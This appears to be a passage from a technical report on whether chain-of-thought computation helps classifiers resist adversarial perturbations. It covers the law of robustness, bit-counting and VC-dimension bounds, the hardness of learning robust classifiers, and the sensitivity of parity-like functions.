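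| Peter | larger deviations allowed | $p$ bounded weights | $\sqrt{nd/p}$, or $n\sqrt d/p$ for $p$ far above $n$ |

More parameters also don't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and others on random-feature models, which stay non-robust at every size by the measure used in that work.

### Long chains and the depth term

Bubeck and Sellke count a weight shared by several connections only once. A chain of thought reuses the same layers at every step, so it leaves the parameter count $p$ unchanged.

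Their theorem for deep networks does contain the depth $D$, however:

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}.$$

Taken literally, the formula implies that going from one pass to 10,000 tokens lowers the bound by a factor of 100, because it multiplies $D$ by 10,000. Having 10,000 times as many weights would lower the bound by the same amount.

The depth term comes from the rounding step in the proof. A small change to a weight can grow as it passes through layer after layer, so a deeper network needs a finer grid, and the logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to $D$. If $\bar B$ is an upper limit on the product of the layers' norms (the most by which each layer can magnify a difference, counted as 1 if it is smaller), the bound improves to

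$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log \bar B}}.$$

When $\bar B$ is only polynomial in the size of the problem, the bound barely depends on depth. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network for which the weaker formula is tight at large depth. A lower bound that falls as $D$ grows therefore isn't evidence that deeper networks are more robust.

This improvement is only partial for a chain of thought, because the same layers run at every step and their norms enter the product each time. If each of 100 layers magnifies differences by at most 1%, then over 10,000 tokens $\log \bar B$ is still about 10,000, and it doubles when the chain doubles. The formula also requires the output to change smoothly with the weights. In a chain, a tiny change to a weight can alter which token scores highest, and everything after that token may change, in which case the rounding argument fails altogether.

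### Counting the classifiers

In practice, weights have finite precision, so there is no need to round them. With $p$ weights of $b$ bits each, a model can compute at most $2^{pb}$ different classifiers, however long its chain. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, state the general fact that running every generator in a finite family for $T$ steps yields no more input-output maps than there are generators.

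Bubeck and Sellke also prove the law for finite families, without any condition on how the functions depend on weights. Substituting $2^{pb}$ for the size of the family gives

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{100}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,pb\,\ln 2}}.$$

The count does not depend on the length of the chain. A designer who picks the length after seeing the data gains very little, because choosing among a trillion lengths adds only 40 bits to $pb$. Sampling tokens randomly doesn't help either, since the count is the same for every fixed sequence of random draws.

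The formula has one remaining gap. A classifier that writes its answer as a token has no meaningful Lipschitz constant on continuous inputs, because its output jumps from one label to another. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the constant with the average distance $S(f)$ from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite family $\mathcal F$ with $\ln|\mathcal F| \ge n$, isoperimetric inputs and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, they prove that any classifier whose training error is clearly below the family's best possible error has

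$$S(f) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|\mathcal F|}{nd}}.$$

A classifier with a small adversarial loss at radius $r$ must have an $S(f)$ of nearly $r$ or more, because most inputs are then at least $r$ from the boundary. For a model with a chain of thought, $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is again at most $pb \ln 2$, so a constant average distance requires about $nd$ bits of weights. von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance grew with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although widening a network does not test the effect of serial steps.

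### A version for text

These theorems mostly use Euclidean distance, but an adversary who attacks text changes tokens. Bubeck and Sellke, and also Peter, note that the proof carries over to other distances as long as smooth functions still concentrate around their averages. They do when the tokens of a text are drawn independently, and the argument is then short enough to give in full. No published version for chains of thought seems to exist.

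Suppose there are $n$ random texts of $m$ tokens each, with half labeled 1 and half labeled −1 at random. A single classifier is fixed, and its chain of thought can be any length.

1. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the classifier labels 1 even after any $r$ changes, and $B$ the corresponding set for −1. A text in $A$ and a text in $B$ differ in more than $2r$ tokens, since otherwise some text halfway between them would need both labels.
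2. Consider the number of changes that separate a random text from $A$. Changing one token alters this number by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent variables, it falls $t$ or more below its average with a probability of at most $e^{-2t^2/m}$, and the same holds for rising above it. The number is 0 on $A$ and more than $2r$ on $B$, so at least one of the two sets has a probability of at most $e^{-2r^2/m}$.
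3. To fit all the labels robustly, the classifier needs $n/2$ texts to land in that rare set, which happens with a probability of at most $e^{-nr^2/m}$.
4. There are at most $2^{pb}$ classifiers. Some classifier can have a good chance of fitting only if

$$pb \;\gtrsim\; \frac{n r^2}{m \ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\frac{n r^2}{m}.$$

For a million texts of 10,000 tokens and an adversary who can change 500 tokens, the formula gives 36 million bits. Fitting the random labels without any robustness takes about a million bits, one per text. Robustness therefore requires extra bits here, and no chain of thought reduces that number. But 36 million bits is only 2.25 million weights at 16 bits each, very few for a language model. If the adversary can change fewer than about 83 tokens, the formula gives less than the one bit per text that an accurate classifier needs anyway, so this version of the law adds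 no requirement for attacks on a handful of words.

### Exponentially large networks

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier can need a much larger number of parameters if it must be robust on new inputs as well as the training set. A network with about $Nd$ parameters can be perfectly robust on $N$ training points whose classes are well separated. But for some tasks, low adversarial loss on the whole distribution requires a network whose size is exponential in $d$, even if the two classes are linearly separable.

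The construction is related to Nakkiran's fragile feature. The first $d-1$ coordinates of an input form a point on a grid with $K$ positions in each direction. An arbitrary rule $\varphi$ assigns a label to each of the $G = K^{d-1}$ grid points. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ if the label is 1 and slightly below if it is −1. The adversary can erase this difference, so a robust classifier has to compute $\varphi$ from the grid point.

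There are $2^G$ possible rules. Li, Jin and colleagues suppose that networks of some size can handle all of them, and combine these networks into one larger network. The larger network can label a constant fraction of the grid points in nearly every way, so its VC dimension is at least $0.05\,G$. The VC dimension of ordinary networks is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, and $G$ is exponential in $d$, so the networks must be exponentially large. The same proof applies to any family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters.

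Counting bits shows directly that a chain of thought can't avoid this. Suppose a model may get 10% of the grid points wrong. Each setting of its weights then serves at most about $2^{0.47G}$ rules, namely those that differ from its own labels on no more than a tenth of the grid. To cover all $2^G$ rules, the model needs at least

$$pb \;\ge\; 0.53\,G$$

bits of weights. With ten grid positions in each direction and 21 dimensions, $G$ is $10^{20}$, and the model needs more than $5 \times 10^{19}$ bits, whether it answers at once or after a trillion steps.

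Real data may have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that if the inputs lie on a well-behaved $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size roughly exponential in $k$ is enough to classify them robustly. They also prove that some tasks on such surfaces require networks of size exponential in $k$.

### What steps do to the VC dimension

If weights have unlimited precision, counting their possible settings no longer bounds the VC dimension, and more steps can increase it. Joshi and colleagues prove that when every token is 0 or 1, running a family of next-token generators for $T$ steps multiplies its VC dimension by at most a constant times $T$. For some families, the VC dimension grows in proportion to $T$.

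*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple example. Each generator stores an infinite string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the stored string, the generator writes the string's next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. For one step, the family has VC dimension 1. For example, no generator answers 1 to both of the prompts 0 and 00, because a generator that answers 1 to the first has a stored string that starts with 01, which the second doesn't match.

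After three steps, though, the family can label the prompts 0, 00 and 000 in all eight ways. A generator that stores 000101 ends with its fourth bit on 0, its fifth on 00 and its sixth on 000, so its answers are 1, 0 and 1. Other stored strings give the other seven labelings. In general, the family has VC dimension $T$ after $T$ steps.

Hanneke and colleagues show that nearly any rate of growth between constant and linear is possible, depending on the family. Li, Jin and colleagues' lower bound therefore still holds for chains of polynomial length, because a polynomial VC dimension stays polynomial after a polynomial number of steps. The VC argument could fail for a chain of exponential length. In the example, however, the steps only read out information already in the stored string, and a string of $s$ bits has nothing left to read after $s$ steps. With finite precision, the VC dimension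 cannot exceed $pb$.

Joshi and colleagues' example of linear thresholds illustrates both limits. The generator takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits and writes 1 if the sum is large enough. The general theorem allows the VC dimension to grow like $dT$, but growth must stop at around $d^2$ because only about $2^{d^2}$ such generators behave differently on $d$ bits, even though their weights are real numbers. This limit depends on a finite vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues show that if the tokens can be arbitrary real numbers, iteration can turn a finite dimension (a version of VC dimension for real-valued outputs) into an infinite one.

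### One rule or every labelling

All of these bounds are limited in what they prove about chains of thought, because they apply to a family that has to handle random labels or every possible rule. A chain of thought doesn't increase the number of functions a model can compute, but it changes which functions they are, and that change matters to someone who needs only one particular function.

In the permutation task from the previous section, a model that writes running products has zero adversarial loss on lists of any length, using the same small multiplication table. This does not contradict the law of robustness, because the law assumes label noise and the task has none. Bubeck and Sellke say the assumption is necessary, since without noise the family might contain a smooth classifier that is always right.

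Real data sets do contain noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabeled. But a robust classifier has no need to reproduce those mistakes. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that if a network fits its training labels $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, its adversarial squared loss on new inputs exceeds that on the training set by at least

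$$\varepsilon - 2Lr\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon} - L^2r^2,$$

where $r$ is the perturbation radius. When $Lr$ is small, almost the whole benefit of fitting the noise disappears on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke themselves mention that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping did improve robustness. The law is therefore best read as the price of memorizing noise smoothly, which is something current training methods often do but robust classification does not require.

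Li, Jin and colleagues' bound depends on the choice of $\varphi$, but not on noise. Their theorem shows that some rule is hard, and the counting argument shows that most rules are. Suppose instead that the grid has 120 positions in each direction, one for each permutation of five objects, and $\varphi$ multiplies the $d-1$ permutations and compares the first two digits of the product. The inputs have the same geometry as before, with the same fragile last coordinate. But a small transformer can round each coordinate to the nearest grid position and write out the running products in about $d$ steps. Without a chain, the task is as hard as the one in the previous section. So the same set of inputs can require exponentially many parameters or a long chain, depending on the rule that labels them.

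Joshi and colleagues describe the general case in terms of programs. There are only about $2^S$ programs of $S$ bits, so a family of short programs has small capacity by every measure in this section, yet some of these programs run for an enormous number of steps. Joshi and colleagues construct a family of next-token generators that can simulate any Turing machine with $S$ states for $T$ steps. Describing such a machine takes on the order of $S \log S$ bits, however large $T$ is.

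Most natural tasks probably resemble a random rule in some ways and a short program in others, and how much of each is an empirical question. Recognizing a dog's breed in an altered photograph seems to require many stored facts about how dogs look, which a chain of thought can use but can't create. Checking an altered proof or a long calculation requires few facts but many dependent steps. The parameter view is more convincing for tasks like breed recognition, which most experiments on robustness have used.

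### Information from the context

A model can also get information from its context, such as a rule book or a set of labeled examples that an operator supplies along with the input. The counting argument still applies, but it must include this text. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries up to 17 bits, so 100,000 tokens of context add at most 1.7 million bits to $pb$. This is very little compared with the 160 billion bits in a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights, though it may be exactly the information that the weights lack. A database that the model searches during its chain counts in the same way and can be far larger.

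The model's chain-of-thought tokens add nothing to this total, but the model may still need a chain to use the information it was given. For example, the context might hold a multiplication table for an unfamiliar set of operations, and the input might be a long list of them to multiply.

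## The view that the obstacle is learning

Current models may already be able to compute robust classifiers, but training may fail to find them. The explanation would then be one of Nakkiran's other two hypotheses, either (A) that learning a robust classifier takes more examples or (B) that it takes more computation. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is some evidence for this view, because it fitted its perturbed training images but often failed on new ones. If models can already express a robust classifier, they don't need the extra expressivity of a chain of thought, though a chain might still make the classifier easier to learn.

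### The price of robustness in examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that (A) holds for a very simple task. A fair coin picks the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector with $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$, and $g$ is Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in any one coordinate the noise can swamp the signal.

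A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example $x$ by its label $y$ to get a weight vector $w = yx$, then labels a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$. If $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$, the classifier is right when $y'(w \cdot x')$ is positive. This quantity averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier errs on about 0.3% of new inputs.

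An adversary who can move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Most of each weight is leftover noise, so the weights have an average size of almost 5, though 1 would be enough. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$ the shift is about 12,000, and the adversarial loss is about 70%. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels. The shift falls to about 4,300 and the standard deviation to about 1,300, so the attack almost never succeeds.

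In general, averaging a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for robustness, and no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer than $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. After a small number $n$ of examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt n/\sigma$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds all of them, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate, multiplied by the label, from the input. The learner knows nothing about the part of $\theta$ that remains in the input, so it can only guess the label. This argument applies to any model, so a chain of thought cannot reduce the number of examples needed here.

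The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $1$ or $-1$, much like those in Nakkiran's first construction, where rounding restores robustness. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a learner that rounds each coordinate first needs only one. A poor choice of classifier can therefore cause a shortage of examples, which makes (A) and (C) harder to distinguish.

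*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies classes that a linear classifier can separate even after the adversary perturbs the inputs. For some of these tasks in dimension $d$, every algorithm has an expected adversarial loss of at least order $d/n$ after $n$ examples, while a standard algorithm achieves an expected ordinary loss of order $1/n$. If the classes are further apart than robustness requires, an algorithm can also achieve an expected adversarial loss of order $1/n$, regardless of dimension.

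Real images show some sign of a gap. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on growing portions of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

Hypothesis (A) can explain only so much. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that if a finite family $\mathcal F$ contains a robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is enough to find one that is nearly as robust. The learner tries every classifier in the family on the worst perturbations of the training examples and keeps the best. A model with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each can compute at most $2^{pb}$ classifiers, so it needs at most on the order of $pb$ examples, with or without a chain of thought. But trying $2^{pb}$ classifiers is infeasible, which leaves hypothesis (B).

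### Tasks that defeat efficient learners

Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of (B) for learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner works from averages rather than individual examples. Each query returns an average, such as how often the third coordinate is positive when the label is 1, with a small error. Bubeck and colleagues point out that most known learning algorithms fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

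In their task, a simple linear classifier is accurate and easy to learn. With unlimited time, a learner could use polynomially many examples to find a classifier that is robust to perturbations within a large radius. But a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to find one that is robust within only a small radius, even if the errors in the answers to its queries are exponentially small.

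The robust information lies in a few hidden directions, along which the two classes take clearly different values but share many of the same moments with Gaussian noise. For example, one class could take the values $-1$ and $1$ equally often, while the other takes $0$ two thirds of the time and $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ one sixth of the time each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, as a standard Gaussian does, yet every value in one class is at least 0.73 away from every value in the other. The actual construction matches many more moments. Along almost any other direction, the inputs look so much like Gaussian noise that a query reveals almost nothing, and there are exponentially many directions to search.

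This result doesn't cover learning algorithms that don't rely on averages. Degwekar and colleagues built tasks on which every polynomial-time learner fails, under cryptographic assumptions. The first task uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which is easy to compute with its secret key $k$. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random function. $F_k$ replaces the hard function $g$ in their earlier construction, where a leading bit reveals the label and an error-correcting code protects the rest of the input.

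A small network that stores $k$ in its weights can compute $F_k$ and so classify robustly. For a learner without the key, the values of $F_k$ on the training strings do not help predict its value on a new string. Once the adversary erases the leading bit, the learner's classifier can do no better than chance.

The second task is to tell codewords of a random-looking linear code from codewords with every bit flipped. A secret set of parity checks makes this easy, even after a few bits of the input are flipped. A learner can use clean examples to learn to classify clean inputs and even to generate new ones. But to classify inputs with random flips, it would have to solve a form of learning parity with noise, the problem of telling noisy codewords of a random code from random strings. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible. So even a learner that can generate clean data can fail to learn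 a robust classifier.

A chain of thought doesn't overcome this kind of hardness by itself. If a transformer generates chains of polynomial length and is trained for polynomially many updates, the whole procedure is a polynomial-time learner, and the theorems rule out its success.

A chain is also not always necessary to express the missing classifier. Joshi and colleagues cite results showing that even threshold circuits of depth 4 are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption. If such a circuit replaces $F_k$ and plain repetition replaces the code, the robust classifier has constant depth. A transformer whose embedding size can grow polynomially can then compute it in one pass, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from labeled examples.

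### Cryptography or a better algorithm

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and are enough for secret-key encryption. The proof applies the adversary to the inputs of each class, which produces two new distributions:

1. The robust classifier still labels most of these inputs correctly, so the distributions are far apart.
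2. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart, since a learner could have used that algorithm as its classifier.
3. Earlier work shows how to turn any such pair into a one-way function, as long as an efficient program can generate samples from both.

Under further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because failing to learn a robust classifier would produce useful cryptography. They would be very surprised if classifying images led to public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, but we haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

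That guess seems reasonable, but the theorem gives it limited support. The theorem assumes a single efficient adversary that defeats every learner, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge. Real attacks usually target a particular classifier, and a task on which each learner fails against its own adversary need not involve any cryptography. "Efficient" also covers every polynomial running time, including ones far too long to be practical. And the right algorithm might look nothing like the gradient-based training we use for neural networks.

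### Parity with and without worked steps

The difference between learning with some efficient algorithm and learning with gradient-based training is easiest to see with hidden parity. A learner sees random strings of $n$ bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits in the same $k$ unknown positions. Each example gives a linear equation about which positions count, so Gaussian elimination finds them from about $n$ examples. The problem is much harder for gradient-based training because the label is uncorrelated with any set of fewer than $k$ bits, so a nearly correct guess at the positions predicts the label no better than an entirely wrong one.

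Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a one-layer transformer can compute the parity without a chain of thought. But if it trains on answers alone, with limited memory and a fixed number of passes through the data, it needs a number of examples exponential in $k$ to do better than chance.

When each example also includes the running parity, the number of examples needed falls to roughly $n$. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4 and the input is 01010, the chain is 0, 1, 0, because the model starts with bit 1, adds bit 2 and then adds bit 4, modulo 2. Given the previous token, a single input bit determines the next one, and this bit stands out in the gradient. In experiments with 30 bits, Wen and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grew exponentially in $k$ without the chain and linearly with it.

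Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, obtained a similar result in which one gradient update is enough, given slightly more than $n^2$ examples. They use teacher forcing, which means that during training the model reads the correct earlier steps instead of its own. They also trained one-layer transformers on 64-bit strings with 32 secret positions:

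- A model trained on answers alone never improved on guessing.
- A model scored on every step, but reading its own earlier steps, also ended up guessing the answer, because its early mistakes spoiled the later steps.
- A model with teacher forcing solved the task.
- So did a model that read its own steps but had a filter to switch off later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

Kim and Suzuki describe the last model as learning without teacher forcing, but its training still compares every step with the correct one.

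These lower bounds apply only to particular kinds of learner, since Gaussian elimination solves the problem easily. Elimination stops working when the labels are noisy, and the problem becomes learning parity with noise. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for large $k$ then takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. But the problem becomes tractable when the learner sees the intermediate steps, even though these are noisy too. Intermediate steps can therefore remove cryptographic hardness, because they reveal the secret parity function.

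### Examples versus computing time

Joshi and colleagues prove the same for their linear thresholds, where each token depends on a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn the family from final answers alone, assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. That assumption holds if RSA encryption is secure. When whole chains are available, each token gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. A thousand chains of 100 tokens give 100,000 inequalities, and linear programming can find, in polynomial time, weights that satisfy them all.

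So cryptographic hardness remains when a model only gains the ability to write a chain of thought, but it can disappear when someone who knows the secret supplies the steps. That person already has a robust classifier, though, and could provide it directly. For natural tasks, the more useful case is a supervisor who can break a problem into steps but can't program a computer to carry them out.

Worked steps can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. For a family of next-token rules with VC dimension $d$ and chains of $T$ tokens, Joshi and colleagues showed that learning from answers alone can take about $dT$ examples, while about $d\log T$ are enough with full chains. Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on $T$ when chains are available, but their bound includes a constant that can be much larger than $d$. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via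 Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) reach the best possible rate for binary tokens, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. They train several models on random resamples of the data and let them vote on every token. For chains of 10,000 tokens and a 1% chance of failure, 21 models are enough. A single model has to get every step right, but voting can correct its errors because different models tend to err at different steps.

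This saving matters less for a model with finite-precision weights, for which about $pb$ examples are enough even without chains. Joshi and colleagues think the greatest advantage of training on chains is perhaps that it reduces computing time.

### From short lists to long ones

Parity is in TC0, so these results leave open whether a transformer can learn a chain of thought for a task that seems to require one. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can. The transformer learns to apply a list of operations to a starting state and write the new state after each one. When the operations are permutations of five or more objects, this task includes NC1-complete problems.

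How well the model handles lists longer than those it trained on depends on the operations. If exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other, training on lists of a fixed length is enough for much longer ones. But if the state is the position of one of five objects, 24 of the 120 permutations move it from place 2 to place 4, so other entries in the list can have the same effect as the right one and draw the model's attention away from it. The model then handles lists only a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

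The permutation task from earlier in this report is the favourable kind, because its chain writes out the whole running product and exactly one permutation turns one product into another. For the other kind, Huang and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own chains. Each round roughly doubles the length it can handle, up to the limit of their setting.

### Steps that nobody writes down

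For most natural tasks, no one has correct intermediate steps to train on. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, on a task that requires following a path through a graph. A simple transformer learned the step-by-step method without being shown the steps, but only if the training data contained enough problems that need few steps. As the share of such problems went to zero, learning became infeasible.

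*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a curriculum for parity in which the model first learns the parity of a few bits, then of longer inputs, adding one bit at a time. At each stage the model reuses an internal token from the previous stage, and the training doesn't specify what that token should contain. The final answers to shorter problems take the place of intermediate targets.

| Source | Task | What the training data supplies |
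|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | hidden parity | correct steps for every example |
| Kim and Suzuki | hidden parity | correct steps for every example |
| Joshi and colleagues | repeated threshold rules | correct steps for every example |
| Huang and colleagues | applying a list of operations | correct steps for short lists; in self-training, the model writes the longer chains |
| *Learn Your Own Thoughts* | parity | answers to every shorter version of the problem |
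| Ran-Milo and colleagues | following a path in a graph | answers only, but with enough short problems |

None of these methods can make the cryptographic tasks learnable from labeled examples of the full problem alone. They can help when a task is hard because intermediate targets are missing and someone can supply either those targets or easier versions of the task.

### Chains for attacked inputs

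The learning guarantees in this table apply to inputs from the training distribution, with no adversary. In the permutation task, training on worked steps for clean inputs would not be enough to make a model robust. All three copies of each permutation agree on clean inputs, so a model could read only the first copy, still write every running product correctly, and then copy its answer from the leading label. It would match every token of every training chain, but an adversary could still fool it with a single change.

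Training therefore has to include chains for attacked inputs. One way is to apply a random allowed change to each training input and supply the correct chain for the original list. If there are $M$ possible changes and the learned model errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of randomly changed inputs, then

$$\text{AdvLoss} \le M\varepsilon,$$

because the chance that at least one change succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances. For lists of 100 permutations and a one-token adversary, $M$ is about 36,000. An adversarial loss of 1% then requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million on random changes. By the rate that Altabaa and colleagues prove, this multiplies the number of examples by about 36,000 compared with learning to 1% error on the randomly changed inputs. The cost is polynomial for one change, but $M$ grows exponentially with the number of tokens the adversary can alter.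 A model that learned the majority vote as a general rule would need far fewer examples than this bound suggests, but none of these theorems guarantees that it would.

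## Whether step-by-step computation is stable under small changes

Even a perfectly trained chain of thought might be poorly suited to robust classification, because the textbook functions it makes possible are among the least stable. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, and replacing one permutation in a list with a different one always changes the product. A robust classifier must give the same answer on every input near a given one.

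### How fragile the textbook functions are

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-symbol changes that alter its output there, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length. Parity has the highest possible value, $n$, on every string of $n$ bits. The permutation label used earlier, which is whether the product sends 1 to a smaller number than it sends 2, is also highly sensitive. An adversary can replace any one of the $n$ permutations in a list with any of 119 others. Each replacement gives a different product, and 60 of the 119 products have the opposite label. A random replacement therefore flips the label with probability 60/119, or about 50.4%, and every list has a sensitivity of $60n$.

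If the input is only the list, no classifier is robust at a radius of one token, however much computation it does. Swapping the first two digits of the last permutation swaps the first two digits of the product, which flips the label. In the earlier example, changing 51234 to 15234 changes the product from 54312 to 45312. All lists can therefore be grouped into pairs that differ in one token and have opposite labels. A classifier that is robust on one list in a pair must give the other the same label, which is wrong. Any classifier therefore has an adversarial loss of at least ½, and always answering 0 achieves this.

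*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness and notes that sensitivity measures are closely tied to the number of input bits a procedure has to check before it can answer. This kind of complexity differs from circuit depth, since parity depends on every input bit but a constant-depth TC0 circuit computes it.

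Average sensitivity is also a poor guide to robustness, as three functions of 999 random bits show:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which some single flip changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| first bit | 1 | 100% |
| majority | about 25 | about 5% |
| parity | 999 | 100% |

A function that outputs its first bit is one of the least sensitive functions, but an adversary always knows which bit to flip to change the output. The classifier that copies the leading label in the permutation task is such a function. Majority is 25 times as sensitive on average, but it is sensitive only on near-ties, which are rare.

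Language models seem to share some of the weakness of the function that returns the first bit, whose output depends on a single input. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) found that only 5 to 10 tokens in a 256-token text had a large influence on the outputs of three models, with the first and last tokens mattering most. The paper proposes replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, which measures how well an output survives random noise on all inputs at once. Noise stability describes these models better but, like average sensitivity, it doesn't reveal this weakness. If each bit keeps a correlation of 0.99 with its original value, the first-bit function scores 0.99 out of 1 and parity scores about 0.00004.

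### Smooth classifiers for separated classes

There is good evidence that robust classifiers of real images can be smooth. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how close images of different classes come to each other in four collections, with distance defined as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Ratio |
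|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. A ratio above 2 means that no attack can move images of two different classes to the same point. Yang and colleagues prove that a smooth robust classifier then exists. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all inputs in the two classes, at least $2r$ apart. The classifier outputs the sign of

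$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

Moving an input by $\delta$ changes each distance by at most $\delta$, so $f$ changes by at most $\delta/r$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. On an unperturbed input, one distance is 0 and the other is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1 or at most −1, and moving the input by less than $r$ cannot change the sign of $f$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, and an attack of size 0.031 changes $f$ by at most 0.29.

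In practice, smoother networks are usually more robust, but the relation is loose. Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply each network's output changed near test images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a steepness of 426 and 0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 26 and 43.5%. A method that only penalizes steep gradients reached a similar steepness, 28.5, but only 21.3% accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained network was also about 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than the data.

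Their measurements support this less firmly than the theorem might suggest. Sampled images are sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the full classes may be much closer together than their samples. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some successful attacks on CIFAR-10 had made the image ambiguous, which could not happen if the full classes were as far apart as the samples.

### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

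Transformers that answer without a chain of thought tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to the averaging in attention. Without layer normalization, flipping one of $n$ bits changes the model's output at any other position by only $O(1/n)$. To compute parity, layer normalization has to magnify this difference enough to change the answer, and it also magnifies small changes to the weights.

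Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a very small distance in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes a function $f$ with outputs 1 and −1, they prove that on long inputs

$$\text{sharpness} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity of } f}{n},$$

apart from a correction that shrinks exponentially with the embedding size. For parity the right side is 1, however small the movement of the weights. For majority and the first bit it goes to 0. Weights that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated points that training is unlikely to find, even though they exist. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds a related explanation: to compute parity, the small network inside a layer has to approximate an oscillating function, which makes the training loss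 curve sharply around the solution.

The experiments agree with the theory. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. They also trained models on some of the inputs to random ten-bit functions, and the models generalized to the remaining inputs with functions less sensitive than the true ones.

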